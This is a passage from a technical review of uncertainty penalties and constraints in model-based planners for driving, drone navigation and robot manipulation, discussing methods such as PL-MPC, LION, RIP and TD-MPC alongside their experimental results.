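A designer can also set a limit on uncertainty and let an algorithm find the weight that enforces it. The planner then looks for the highest return among plans whose uncertainty is at most a budget d. In the usual method, λ becomes a *Lagrange multiplier*, which rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it has room to spare:

new λ = max { 0, old λ + step size × (uncertainty − d) }

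Suppose d is 1, the step size is 0.5 and λ is 2. If the chosen plan has an uncertainty of 1.4, λ rises to 2.2. If the next plan has an uncertainty of 0.8, λ falls to 2.1. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, λ keeps rising until it is about 10 times larger, and the robot then behaves as before.

The budget doesn't depend on the reward scale, but it does depend on the scale of the latent space. A designer can set it from the recordings, for example at the uncertainty that 5% of held-out plans exceed. But the recordings don't show how much uncertainty the agent can safely accept, so the designer still has to choose that limit. If every available plan exceeds the budget, λ keeps growing until the planner ignores its task and only minimizes uncertainty.

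MUARL, a 2026 extension of TD-MPC2 described in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, has two such multipliers. One limits predicted safety costs, such as collisions, and the other limits model uncertainty. MPPI searches for plans under both.

MUARL estimates uncertainty by *evidential deep learning*, which saves computation by using one network instead of an ensemble. In the common version for numerical predictions, the network outputs a prediction, an estimate of the noise variance and an amount of evidence, which works like a count of imaginary observations. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by this count. With a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25 for a count of 4 and 0.01 for a count of 100. But the network learns the count from familiar states, so it isn't directly trained to output a low count elsewhere.

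In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's evidential uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs much better than ensembles or a density model did. On the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, MUARL had lower total safety costs than the methods it was compared with, and competitive task performance. Since the planner also limits safety costs directly, the lower costs don't by themselves show that the uncertainty limit helped.

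A fixed limit may be wrong for an agent whose model keeps improving. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) therefore uses a learned estimate of future safety costs to adjust the safety threshold as the agent learns, so that the agent takes more risks over time. This approach needs experience in the environment, which an agent limited to recorded data doesn't have.

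### Raising the weight when disagreement is unusual

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, make the weight depend on how unusual the current disagreement is. Their planner, PL-MPC, also belongs to the TD-MPC family. It penalizes only the estimate of return beyond the three-step horizon:

penalized estimate = estimate − η(u) × u

η(u) = 0.5 × sigmoid( (u − recent mean of u) / recent standard deviation of u )

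Here u is the standard deviation of the value networks' estimates. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0, so the weight η lies between 0 and 0.5. The table shows the penalty when u has recently averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Disagreement u | Weight η | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 2.6 |

Unlike TD-MPC2's formula, this one keeps the same balance between return and penalty when rewards are rescaled. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies u and its recent mean and standard deviation by 10, so η stays the same and the penalty grows in proportion to the return.

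The weakness is that the penalty shrinks if the agent stays in an unfamiliar region. If u averages 20 there, the recent mean rises to 20 and η falls back from almost 0.5 to 0.25, so the penalty on a typical plan is 5 instead of 10. This may suit an agent that is learning from its new experience, but if the model is fixed, the smaller penalty does less to keep the agent near the model's training data.

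Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested PL-MPC on simulated humanoid tasks, where the agent learned by acting. They removed the penalty on the two tasks where PL-MPC had gained most over the planner it builds on. The average return fell from 387 to 206 on a balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task, and the success rate fell from 19% to 0 on both. The full method's results varied greatly across its three training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200. They compared the full method with a version that had no penalty, so the results don't show that an adaptive weight is better than a fixed one.

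Boyalakuntla and colleagues kept the maximum penalty weight at 0.5 across the benchmark instead of tuning it for each task. They also trained PL-MPC in a simulator to fit a wrench over a nut, then transferred it to a real robot arm without further training. It succeeded in 23 of 31 trials, compared with 19 of 31 for the planner it builds on. That difference could be due to chance, or to PL-MPC training its value networks and policy differently from the older planner. They caution that disagreement is not a calibrated estimate of error.

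### Leaving the weight to the operator

LION, the method that Swazinna and colleagues propose, lets the operator change the balance while the system is running. It trains a policy with the objective

λ × predicted reward − (1 − λ) × squared distance from the old controller's action

In LION, a higher λ means a weaker penalty. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the controller that recorded the data, and at λ = 1 it maximizes predicted reward alone. Setting λ = 0.2 is equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. LION penalizes unfamiliar actions rather than model uncertainty, although it also partly accounts for uncertainty by using the lowest reward that any ensemble member predicts.

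The policy takes λ as an input. According to the follow-up paper *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023), LION draws a random λ for each simulated trajectory during training, so that one network learns the whole range of behavior. Most draws are close to 0 or 1 because Swazinna and colleagues found the extremes harder to learn than the values between them.

In the suggested procedure, the operator starts λ at 0, checks that the system behaves as it used to, and raises λ in steps of 0.05 until performance drops, then goes back one step and stops. The table shows the results on three datasets from a simulated industrial plant, where returns closer to zero are better. The last column shows results for the same procedure with separately trained MOPO policies, starting from a high penalty weight and lowering it.

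| Controller that recorded the data | Random actions in the data | Final λ | Settings tried | LION's return | MOPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 1.0 | 21 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre | None | 0.2 | 6 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimized | 60% | 0.35 | 9 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The search worked poorly for MOPO because policies trained with slightly different weights often behaved very differently. On all three datasets, the search stopped at or next to its starting point. LION's performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell as λ changed, because one network had to cover every setting. With the best λ, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of 16 datasets.

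An operator can also adjust a deployment-time penalty in this way, but the planner's behavior may not change smoothly. The delivery robot keeps to its usual route at every weight above 2 and switches to the shortcut just below 2, so lowering the weight gradually gives the operator no warning before the switch.

Every increase in λ under this procedure is still a trial in the target environment, although the trials are cautious and a person can stop them. That is enough for a plant whose output declines a little when the setting is wrong, but not for a machine that the first bad plan could destroy.

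### Which methods need no trials

Only two of these approaches can set a weight for a new system entirely from recorded data.

| Method | What determines the weight | Trials in the target environment |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Held-out recordings and a chosen error rate | None |
| TOReL | Predicted returns in an ensemble | None |
| TD-MPC2's scaled penalty | Scores on the 80 test tasks | Yes, to choose c |
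| MUARL | A budget and learned multipliers | Yes, the agent learns by acting |
| PL-MPC | Recent disagreement and a fixed maximum | Yes on the benchmark, none on the robot arm |
| LION | The operator's judgment | Yes, one for each setting |

Tuning on the test tasks can make a penalty look more useful than it would be to someone who has to choose a weight in advance. TD-MPC2's score of 62.0 is the best of three penalized settings. Picking one of the three at random would have given an average score of 54.8, slightly below the 56.5 the agent scored without a penalty.

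## Results in driving and navigation

Driving was an early application of uncertainty penalties because recordings of human driving are plentiful and researchers can't let cars crash to tune the penalty weight. The three main experiments date from 2017 to 2020. Their networks are outdated, but each experiment compared similar systems with and without an allowance for uncertainty, so the results are easier to interpret than those of many newer systems.

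### Slowing down when a collision is uncertain

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, let a small drone and a one-tenth-scale car learn about obstacles by hitting them, and used uncertainty to keep the collisions slow. Their planner uses MPC with a fixed set of candidates: 190 straight paths at various angles and speeds for the drone, and 49 curved ones for the car. A network takes the camera image and a candidate's controls and outputs a number f, which the logistic function L turns into a probability of collision. An ensemble of such networks gives a range of values for f, and the planner uses a cautious estimate:

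collision probability = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

It multiplies this probability by a fixed weight and the square of the robot's speed, then adds the result to the plan's cost.

Suppose the mean of f is −3 in both a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar one, but its standard deviation is 0.5 in the familiar corridor and 3 in the unfamiliar one. With λ = 0, the estimated collision probability is about 5% in both. With λ = 1, it is 8% in the familiar corridor and 50% in the unfamiliar one. The penalty still allows the drone to enter the unfamiliar corridor, but the drone would have to fly at about 40% of its speed in the familiar one to incur the same collision cost.

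The planner uses the spread of f because the logistic function hides disagreement when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If the networks' values of f range from −12 to −4, they all predict a collision probability below 2% and appear to agree.

In simulation, the drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 meters per second. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to that speed but had fast collisions while learning. With the term, its collisions were slower, but a large λ also slowed its learning.

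Kahn and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty mattered or whether any extra caution would have worked. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant, which raises the estimated collision probability everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and reduced its task performance. A constant of 100 made it much safer but greatly reduced performance. Increasing the weight on collisions didn't make training safer. Few papers include this control, and its results are good evidence that the ensemble distinguished risky situations from safe ones.

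The tests on real robots were smaller. The drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. During training, the car had 13% fewer collisions above 0.6 meters per second with λ = 1, in only two runs per setting. By the end of training, it completed almost 70% of its drives without a collision, whether or not the uncertainty term was used.

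These robots could keep gathering data, and their planner compared at most 190 fixed candidates, so they faced an easier problem than an agent with offline data and a more powerful search.

### Learning from highway recordings

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) used only offline data. The data came from 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings of a stretch of Interstate 80 in California and contained 5,596 car trajectories, or about two million transitions. They trained a world model on this data to predict a car's position, its speed and an overhead image of the surrounding traffic.

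They applied the penalty while training a policy inside this model, not when the policy chose its actions on the road. The training objective was to minimize

predicted driving cost + 0.5 × uncertainty cost

where the driving cost rises when the car gets close to other vehicles or overlaps a lane marking.

To measure uncertainty, Henaff and colleagues used *dropout*, which switches off random units in a network. Repeating a prediction with different units switched off can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation. They summed the variance of these predictions, subtracted the average variance on the training data for the same number of steps ahead, divided by the standard deviation of that training variance, and set negative results to zero. Uncertainty at or below the training average therefore adds no penalty, and the penalty doesn't grow merely because predictions further ahead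 are less certain.

In the test, the policy controlled one car in the recorded traffic. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Driver | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty cost | Mean distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| Policy trained with the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |
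| Constant speed and direction | – | – | 87.3 m | 16.2% |
| Recorded human drivers | – | – | 209.4 m | 100% |

The policy trained without the penalty had less than half the predicted cost of the policy trained with it, but never reached the end. It did worse than a car that neither steered nor braked, which is strong evidence of model exploitation. The main experiments also tested the penalty directly, using the same deterministic model and three training runs per method. The success rate was 69.1% with the penalty and 0% without it.

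Henaff and colleagues also trained a policy to reproduce the recorded trajectories over many steps in the same deterministic model. It succeeded in 63.7% of runs, almost as often as the policy trained with an uncertainty penalty. Much of the improvement may therefore come from staying close to human driving, which both methods encourage.

The test may favor familiar behavior. The other cars repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the controlled car. This makes driving harder, since a real driver might brake to avoid a collision. But the recorded drivers had reacted to the human driver the policy replaced, so a policy that drove much like that human would find the same gaps in traffic, while one that drove well in some other way might not.

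### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied caution when the car chose its plan. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), uses an ensemble, but its members are not world models. Each member estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path in the current scene:

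score of a path = combined log-likelihood from the ensemble + closeness to the goal

The planner adjusts the path by gradient steps to raise this score, and a separate controller turns the path into steering, braking and throttle. Like MBOP, RIP favors actions that the recorded driver might have taken. The ensemble is useful in unfamiliar scenes, where its members may disagree about what the expert would do.

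The researchers compared four ways to get the log-likelihood: using a single model, or taking the highest, average, or lowest value from the ensemble. Taking the lowest is a form of worst-case planning and resembles the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed.

The training data were recordings of the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, in one simulated town. The test was a new benchmark called CARNOVEL, which has 27 routes through scenes that this town lacks, such as hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles. Each method drove each route ten times. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

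| Log-likelihood used | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, highest | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, lowest | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

Most of the gain came from using an ensemble rather than from choosing the minimum. Replacing the single model with the ensemble's average raised success by 10 to 28 percentage points. Replacing the average with the minimum changed success by −10 to +4 points. The standard errors are often above 10 points, so the results can't show which of the two cautious rules is better.

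However, planning with several models did no better overall than planning with one when the planner took the highest value. In *Learning from World Feedback*, planning with three models led to more collisions than planning with one. The rule for combining the models' values must prevent a single overoptimistic model from determining the plan.

RIP's averaging rule averages the logarithms of the models' likelihoods, so one very low likelihood can rule out a path, much as it would under the minimum. Suppose three models give one path likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and give another path 0.3 each. An ordinary average favors the first path, by 0.6 to 0.3. Averaging the logarithms ranks the paths by their geometric means, which are about 0.04 for the first and 0.3 for the second. This probably explains why the average and the minimum performed so similarly. The result therefore doesn't show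 that a plain average of predicted returns would be cautious enough.

Filos and colleagues also tried replacing the gradient steps with a choice from 64 fixed paths that represented the expert's driving. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. At a roundabout, for example, there may be no suitable path among the 64, however well the ensemble ranks them.

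RIP also predicted human driving slightly better than a single model on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the average distance between the planned and actual paths was 3.64 meters with one model, 3.39 when RIP scored plans by the ensemble's average and 3.29 when it used the ensemble's minimum. RIP didn't drive a car in this test, and the researchers couldn't control how far the test scenes differed from the training data.

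### Warnings before a crash

Even with RIP, more than half of the roundabout runs failed, but a warning could let the car hand over control before it crashed. To test whether uncertainty could provide that warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and examined its uncertainty four seconds before each crash. The variance of the ensemble's log-likelihoods was a useful warning sign, but a single model's likelihood was not, because it doesn't measure how much models trained on the same data disagree. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a single model's likelihood also failed as a test of whether images were familiar.

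RIP's warning signal, the variance of log-likelihoods, may not work as well for world models. Lu and colleagues compared measures of uncertainty for learned dynamics and found that this variance was one of the two worst. The two results don't conflict, because that comparison concerned errors in the predicted next state, while RIP's models score whole paths.

An extension called AdaRIP hands control to an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, then retrains on the expert's demonstrations. The researchers set the threshold on validation data to achieve a chosen rate of missed warnings. In their tests, CARLA's autopilot served as the expert, and success on the hardest scenes rose as it provided more demonstrations. AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and can forget what it learned before.

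### Driving planners since 2025

UncAD, a newer driving system described in *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), comes close to penalizing world-model uncertainty at deployment. It estimates how reliable each point on its map of the road is, then ranks candidate trajectories by their collision risk and by its confidence in the map. These estimates cover uncertainty about where the road is now, but not errors in a world model's predictions of what will happen next.

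A planner in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar actions instead. It uses CEM to find driving plans whose predicted result looks like a goal image. A second network, trained on action sequences from the training scenes, predicts actions for reaching the goal. The planner starts its search near these actions and uses them to score plans. In the simulator MetaDrive, this raised success from 88.8% to 99.3% with the same search budget. Because the second network affected both the starting point and the score, the gain can't be attributed to the scoring alone.

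That comparison understates the effect on the harder runs, the 86 that started more than five meters from the goal. The full system failed on one of them. If starts within five meters count as successes, an overall success rate of 99.3% implies about 150 starts, 64 of them within that distance. On the other 86, success would have risen from about 80% to 99%.

Other systems use uncertainty to trigger a separate response.

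- EnDfuser, from *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), generates 128 candidate trajectories for each scene and applies a simple safety rule based on them. The rule raised the driving score by 1.7% on a CARLA benchmark. However, a wide spread of trajectories can also mean that a familiar junction has several good exits.
- *Centaur* (2025) measures how evenly its scores are spread over five driving directions. It uses this uncertainty as a training signal to adjust the planner's network while the car is driving.
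- SAGE, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, introduced, hands control to an expert or backup policy when a combination of predicted danger and uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

SAGE lowers that threshold when its world model has recently predicted badly. Suppose danger is 0.1, uncertainty is 0.7, and SAGE weights them equally, giving a combined value of 0.4. If the threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, the policy would keep control of the car after a series of good predictions but lose it after a series of bad ones. The adjustment responds to errors that the ensemble failed to anticipate, but only after the car has encountered them.

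Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulation, in recorded traffic scenarios and on a real mobile robot. SAGE's uncertainty term is the average of the standard deviations that the ensemble members predict. Like MOPO's original penalty, it therefore measures predicted noise instead of disagreement among the members, although Hu and colleagues describe it as epistemic.

*DriveMind* (2026) keeps several interpretations of a traffic scene, instead of relying on a single one from the current image, and tracks how evenly its belief is spread across them. It shifts belief among them as the scene becomes clearer. This may help when a cyclist's intentions are unclear, but the spread of belief doesn't indicate whether the scene resembles the training data. If every interpretation is wrong, the system may still become confident in one of them.

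Some planners that use world models rank candidate trajectories only by their predicted quality. *World4Drive* (2025) executes the trajectory with the highest learned score. The planner in *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) adds up the predicted rewards of each trajectory, selects the best few and averages their first actions. Averaging makes the car less dependent on one overrated trajectory, but it doesn't help if the model overrates all the selected trajectories in the same way.

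None of these works documents an uncertainty penalty in a driving company's deployed planner, but most describe research prototypes, so this is weak evidence about what companies use on public roads. According to *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving*, planners that choose from a finite set of trajectories are popular in production vehicles because their computing time is predictable. Adding a penalty to such a planner would be simple, but the poor results with 64 fixed paths on CARNOVEL suggest that it would help little if the set contained no suitable trajectory. Zidan and colleagues describe how developers also use world models to simulate rare dangers, such as collisions and sudden braking, and test planners against them.

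### Forgiving uncertainty in drone navigation

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation*, use uncertainty in almost the opposite way. Their drone has to find the place shown in a photograph. For each candidate trajectory, the world model predicts the image features the drone's camera would record at the end, and the planner compares them with the photograph's features. An ordinary planner of this kind picks the trajectory with the smallest difference.

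This can reject a good trajectory because of details that the model couldn't have known. If a building hides part of the destination, the model can only predict a blurred average of what might be behind it. Their system, UA-NWM, therefore learns which differences the uncertainty could explain and ignores them:

total difference = explained part + unexplained part

cost = average squared size of the unexplained part

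Suppose there are only two features, and the first depends on what is behind the building. The photograph differs from the prediction for trajectory A by 3 in the first feature and 1 in the second, and from the prediction for trajectory B by 1 and 2. An ordinary planner adds the squared differences, which gives 3² + 1² = 10 for A and 1² + 2² = 5 for B, and chooses B because its total is lower. If the planner ignores the first feature, the totals are 1 for A and 4 for B, so it chooses A.

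The real system learns two directions of plausible variation for each region of the image, at four scales from the whole image down to small patches. It doesn't use the goal photograph to choose these directions. Allowing more than two directions made the rankings worse, probably because the system then treated real errors as plausible variation.

Zhu and colleagues compared UA-NWM with the same world model using ordinary scoring. The candidate trajectories come from a separate policy in the first three rows of the table and from a CEM search in the fourth. Both tests measure how far the chosen trajectory is from the correct one, so lower is better.

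| Candidates | Ordinary score | UA-NWM | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from a policy | 1.39 | 1.26 | 9% |
| 16 from a policy | 1.33 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 32 from a policy | 1.27 | 1.09 | 14% |
| CEM search | 1.26 | 1.22 | 3% |

Forgiving uncertainty helped more as the number of policy candidates grew, so there is no sign that larger sets increased exploitation. The gain was much smaller with CEM. CEM may find trajectories that exploit the forgiving score, but it also produces a different mix of candidates, so the table can't show whether exploitation caused the smaller gain.

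In closed-loop simulation, where the drone replanned as it flew, UA-NWM reached the goal in 76 of 100 episodes, compared with 70 for the ordinary score. This difference could be due to chance. The best earlier world model also succeeded in 70 episodes, but it took about 203 seconds to plan each step, while UA-NWM took 2.7 seconds. A real drone also completed navigation tasks in several places without further training, and planning each trajectory took about nine seconds.

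UA-NWM doesn't penalize the world model's uncertainty, so the drone may fly somewhere unlike the training data if the predicted view could match the photograph. Much of the uncertainty it tolerates is aleatoric, because more training data would not reveal what is behind a particular building. A planner could tolerate this uncertainty and still penalize disagreement among the models in an ensemble, since the two terms would address different kinds of uncertainty.

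Most short segments of existing drone recordings turned by less than 15 degrees, so a model trained on them would have been unreliable in sharp turns. The researchers made sharp turns familiar to the model by generating new trajectories with turns spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. Penalizing uncertainty in a model trained on the original data might instead have kept the drone flying nearly straight.

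## Results in robot manipulation

Robot manipulation is a harder test for an uncertainty penalty than driving, because a robot arm has to touch the objects it moves, while a car should stay clear of the things around it. Contact is hard to predict, since a difference of a few millimeters can determine whether a cup stays in the gripper, tips over or rolls away. Penalizing uncertainty can therefore lead the planner to avoid touching the object at all.

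### The contact problem

Suppose an arm can either hover above a cup or reach down and grasp it, and the planner simulates six steps. Hovering has a predicted return of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1 per step, or 0.6 in total. Grasping has a predicted return of 3. Its uncertainty is 0.1 per step for the first three steps and 1 per step for the last three, after the fingers touch the cup, or 3.3 in total.

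| Penalty weight λ | Hover | Grasp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | Grasp |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.35 | Grasp |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Hover |
| 2 | −0.7 | −3.6 | Hover |

With λ = 1, the arm hovers indefinitely, because replanning presents it with the same choice at every step.

This argument is based on how the penalty works, and researchers have not shown it in a manipulation experiment. The closest observations are that Li and colleagues' walking robots stood still when trained with a heavy penalty, and that more attempts timed out with Seo and colleagues' safety filter.

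Recordings of successful grasps would reduce the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Some uncertainty would remain, because camera images don't show how heavy or slippery a cup is. In *ManiDreams*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) call real-world manipulation "inherently uncertain" and argue that planners should represent this uncertainty, carry it through their predictions and constrain it. Their software library covers uncertainty in perception, physical parameters and model structure.

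If the planner in the example used a constraint instead of a penalty and allowed uncertainty up to 1.5 per step, it would choose the grasp, because uncertainty below the limit does not lower a plan's score. With a limit of 0.5, it would never touch the cup, however high the predicted return.

### A penalized planner on a real arm

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, tested a deployment-time penalty on a real robot arm. They trained TD-MPC, the planner that Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2022, on recorded data, then let it practice each task for 20 trials. The planner gives each sequence of actions the score

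score = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λuₜ) + γʰ (Q_h − λu_h)

The sum runs over the h = 5 planned steps, rₜ is the predicted reward, and Q_h is the estimated return from the end of the plan onward. The uncertainty uₜ is the standard deviation of five value networks' estimates at step t.

The robot arm experiments used λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. With these values, a constant disagreement of 0.5 would lower a plan's score by about 2.3, compared with a maximum possible return of 10.

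Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble of the whole world model might estimate uncertainty better. They instead used several value networks and a single dynamics model so that the planner could run on a real robot. As a result, their penalty can miss errors in the predicted path, as can the later TD-MPC2 penalty.

The robot had three tasks. In "reach", it started with a block in its gripper and had to position the block above a blue square. In "pick", it had to grasp a block and lift it, and in "kitchen", it had to put a pot in a toy sink. The recordings contained 120 attempts at reach, 200 at pick and 216 at kitchen. The researchers confined the gripper to a 30-centimeter cube in reach and pick for safety, a hard limit that didn't depend on the world model.

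The table compares the full method with TD-MPC trained on the same recordings without any of the changes.

| Task | Practice trials | TD-MPC, success | Full method, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 | 50% | 72% |
| Reach | 10 | 67% | 94% |
| Reach | 20 | 78% | 89% |
| Pick | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Pick | 10 | 28% | 33% |
| Pick | 20 | 28% | 50% |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0% | 11% |
| Kitchen | 10 | 33% | 56% |
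| Kitchen | 20 | 61% | 78% |

The full method was never worse than TD-MPC, but each figure averages only 18 trials across two training runs. On reach before practice, the full method succeeded about 13 times and TD-MPC 9 times, a difference that chance could explain. The 11% success rate on kitchen represents two successes.

Before practice, the largest gain was on reach, the only task that didn't require grasping. This fits the contact problem, but TD-MPC without a penalty also scored 0% on pick, so the penalty can't be the only obstacle there. Both planners did far worse than the policy that recorded the pick data they learned from, which had succeeded about half the time. This is contrary to what we would expect from MOPO's theorem if the penalty were well designed. The full method reached 50% only after 20 practice trials.

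### Separating the penalty from the other changes

The full method differs from TD-MPC in four ways:

1. It trains the value networks using only actions that appear in the data, so they learn less from guesses about untried actions.
2. It uses five value networks instead of two.
3. It subtracts the uncertainty penalty during planning.
4. During practice, it draws half of every training batch from the new trials.

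The fourth change has no effect until practice begins, so the results at zero trials reflect the first three together. To separate them, Feng and colleagues removed one component at a time on four simulated D4RL tasks, two with a hopping robot and two with a four-legged robot in a maze. The penalty improved average performance both before and after practice, but they published these results as curves without numbers. They didn't repeat the test on the arm, so there is no way to tell how much of the 22-point gain on reach came from the penalty.

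Results were less favorable on the simulated manipulation tasks than on the real arm. The table shows success rates before and after practice, averaged over five training runs. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, and "mixed" data from the early part of an agent's training.

| Task and data | TD-MPC, before → after | Full method, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Push, medium | 14% → 77% | 35% → 79% |
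| Push, mixed | 59% → 80% | 45% → 64% |
| Pick, medium | 0% → 58% | 0% → 66% |
| Pick, mixed | 0% → 96% | 0% → 88% |

After practice, TD-MPC averaged 78% on these four tests and the full method averaged 74%. On the other five simulated tests, which involved hopping, walking and maze navigation, TD-MPC averaged 37 and the full method 93. The full method's overall lead in simulation, 85 to 55, therefore comes entirely from tasks other than manipulation. TD-MPC almost completely failed at hopping and walking, which left much more room for improvement on those tasks.

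On the real reach task, the recordings mattered more than the planner. With 100 recordings from an imitation policy, neither TD-MPC nor the full method succeeded before practice. Adding 20 exploratory recordings raised the success rate to 50% for TD-MPC and 72% for the full method. More varied data make more states familiar, which the penalty cannot do because it only keeps the robot in states that are already familiar.

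Feng and colleagues also changed the real tasks after training, for example by adding distracting objects or replacing the block with a ketchup bottle. After 20 practice trials, the full method succeeded in 62% to 78% of attempts on four of the five variations. It never succeeded on the fifth, in which the block to pick up was green instead of red. They didn't run plain TD-MPC on these variations, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped or hindered.

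### How the weight affected learning

Feng and colleagues also varied the penalty weight λ on the D4RL tasks. A positive weight almost always did better than zero, both before and during practice, but a weight of 20 sometimes harmed learning during practice. The best weight depended on the task and on whether the agent planned from recordings alone or continued to learn. They used a weight of 1 for the arm and the walking robot, 3 for the maze and 20 for the hopping robot.

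Differences in reward scale don't explain this twentyfold range, because the penalty is in the same units as the return. Disagreement may instead have understated the value networks' errors more on some tasks than on others, but the experiments didn't test this.

A large weight can slow learning because the robot avoids the actions it needs to learn about. Feng and colleagues expect the penalty to shrink as new data reduce the model's uncertainty. This can solve the contact problem if the robot touches the object early. In the cup example, suppose several attempts lower the uncertainty after contact from 1 to 0.3 per step. Grasping then scores 1.8 with λ = 1, well above the score for hovering. But if λ is 1 from the start, the arm never makes those attempts, so its uncertainty about grasping stays high.

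An operator could begin with a small weight λ to allow contact, but the model is least reliable at the start. Feng and colleagues used the same weight before and during practice, and left automatic tuning for future work. They say tuning takes relatively little effort because changing λ requires no retraining, but on a physical robot each new value still needs trials to show whether it works.

### Penalizing disagreement between predicted videos

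Some planners predict future camera images instead of latent states. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) introduces the VP² benchmark, which tests how useful video prediction models are for planning. It has 11 kinds of simulated manipulation task, such as pushing a block off a table or opening a sliding door. The planner generates action sequences with MPPI, uses the model to predict ten video frames for each, and compares these frames with a goal image.

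In the benchmark, one model also predicted a sharp, realistic video in which the slide moved without the robot touching it. A planner that relied on this prediction might never reach for the slide. A disagreement penalty would help only if other ensemble members predicted something different.

To test a penalty, Tian, Finn and Wu trained four video models. For each action sequence, the planner

1. predicts a video with every model,
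2. calculates the task cost from one randomly chosen video,
3. finds the video that differs most from the average of the four, and
4. adds 0.01 times that difference to the cost.

The difference is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The main text describes the result as a penalty, but the formula in the appendix has the opposite sign, which would reward disagreement. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to correct the sign.

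The penalized planner did slightly better than a single model at pushing an upright block off a table, about as well at pushing a green button, and slightly worse at opening the slide. Each result comes from only two control runs. The researchers tried three temperature settings for MPPI and reported the best for each task, both with and without the penalty. With so few runs, picking the best setting could produce small differences by chance.

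This comparison still isolates the penalty better than Feng and colleagues' test on the arm. The task cost comes from one randomly chosen model, so the planner doesn't gain from averaging the predictions. All three tasks used the same weight of 0.01, so a different weight might have produced better or worse results.

Pixel differences may also be a poor measure of uncertainty for manipulation. The penalty may be larger when the models' predictions differ about a shadow that covers much of the image than when they differ about whether the fingers have a firm grip.

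Choosing a video model for the realism of its videos can lead to worse planning. On the slide task, planning with one video model succeeded in 58% of attempts. Adding a training objective for visual realism reduced the model's video-distance score, where lower means more realistic, from 22.5 to 4.9, but success fell to 10%.

Running an ensemble of video models is also slow. One large model took 5.6 seconds to predict ten frames for 200 action sequences on a single graphics processor, so running four in turn would take over 22 seconds. For a diffusion model, which produces video by gradually removing noise, four predictions would take almost 15 minutes.

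### Planning from reward-free data without a penalty

A world model can learn from recordings that contain no rewards, so one set of recordings can be used for many tasks. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PLDM, a planner that uses such a model. PLDM uses MPPI to find actions whose predicted latent states are close to the goal, and it does not penalize uncertainty.

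The PLDM tests cover navigation, not manipulation, but one closely resembles the contact problem. A simulated point had to travel from one room to another through a door. PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when about a third of the recordings passed through the door, and in 34.4% when none did. In the second case, the point could reach its goal only by crossing an area the recordings didn't cover, much as an arm can complete its task only by touching something.

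An uncertainty penalty might have helped by rejecting plans that passed through the wall in the model, but it might also have hurt by penalizing plans that used the door. Sobal and colleagues tested neither possibility. Another method, HILP, succeeded every time with both sets of recordings by learning a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. A better representation can therefore compensate for a gap in the data when an uncertainty penalty alone might not.

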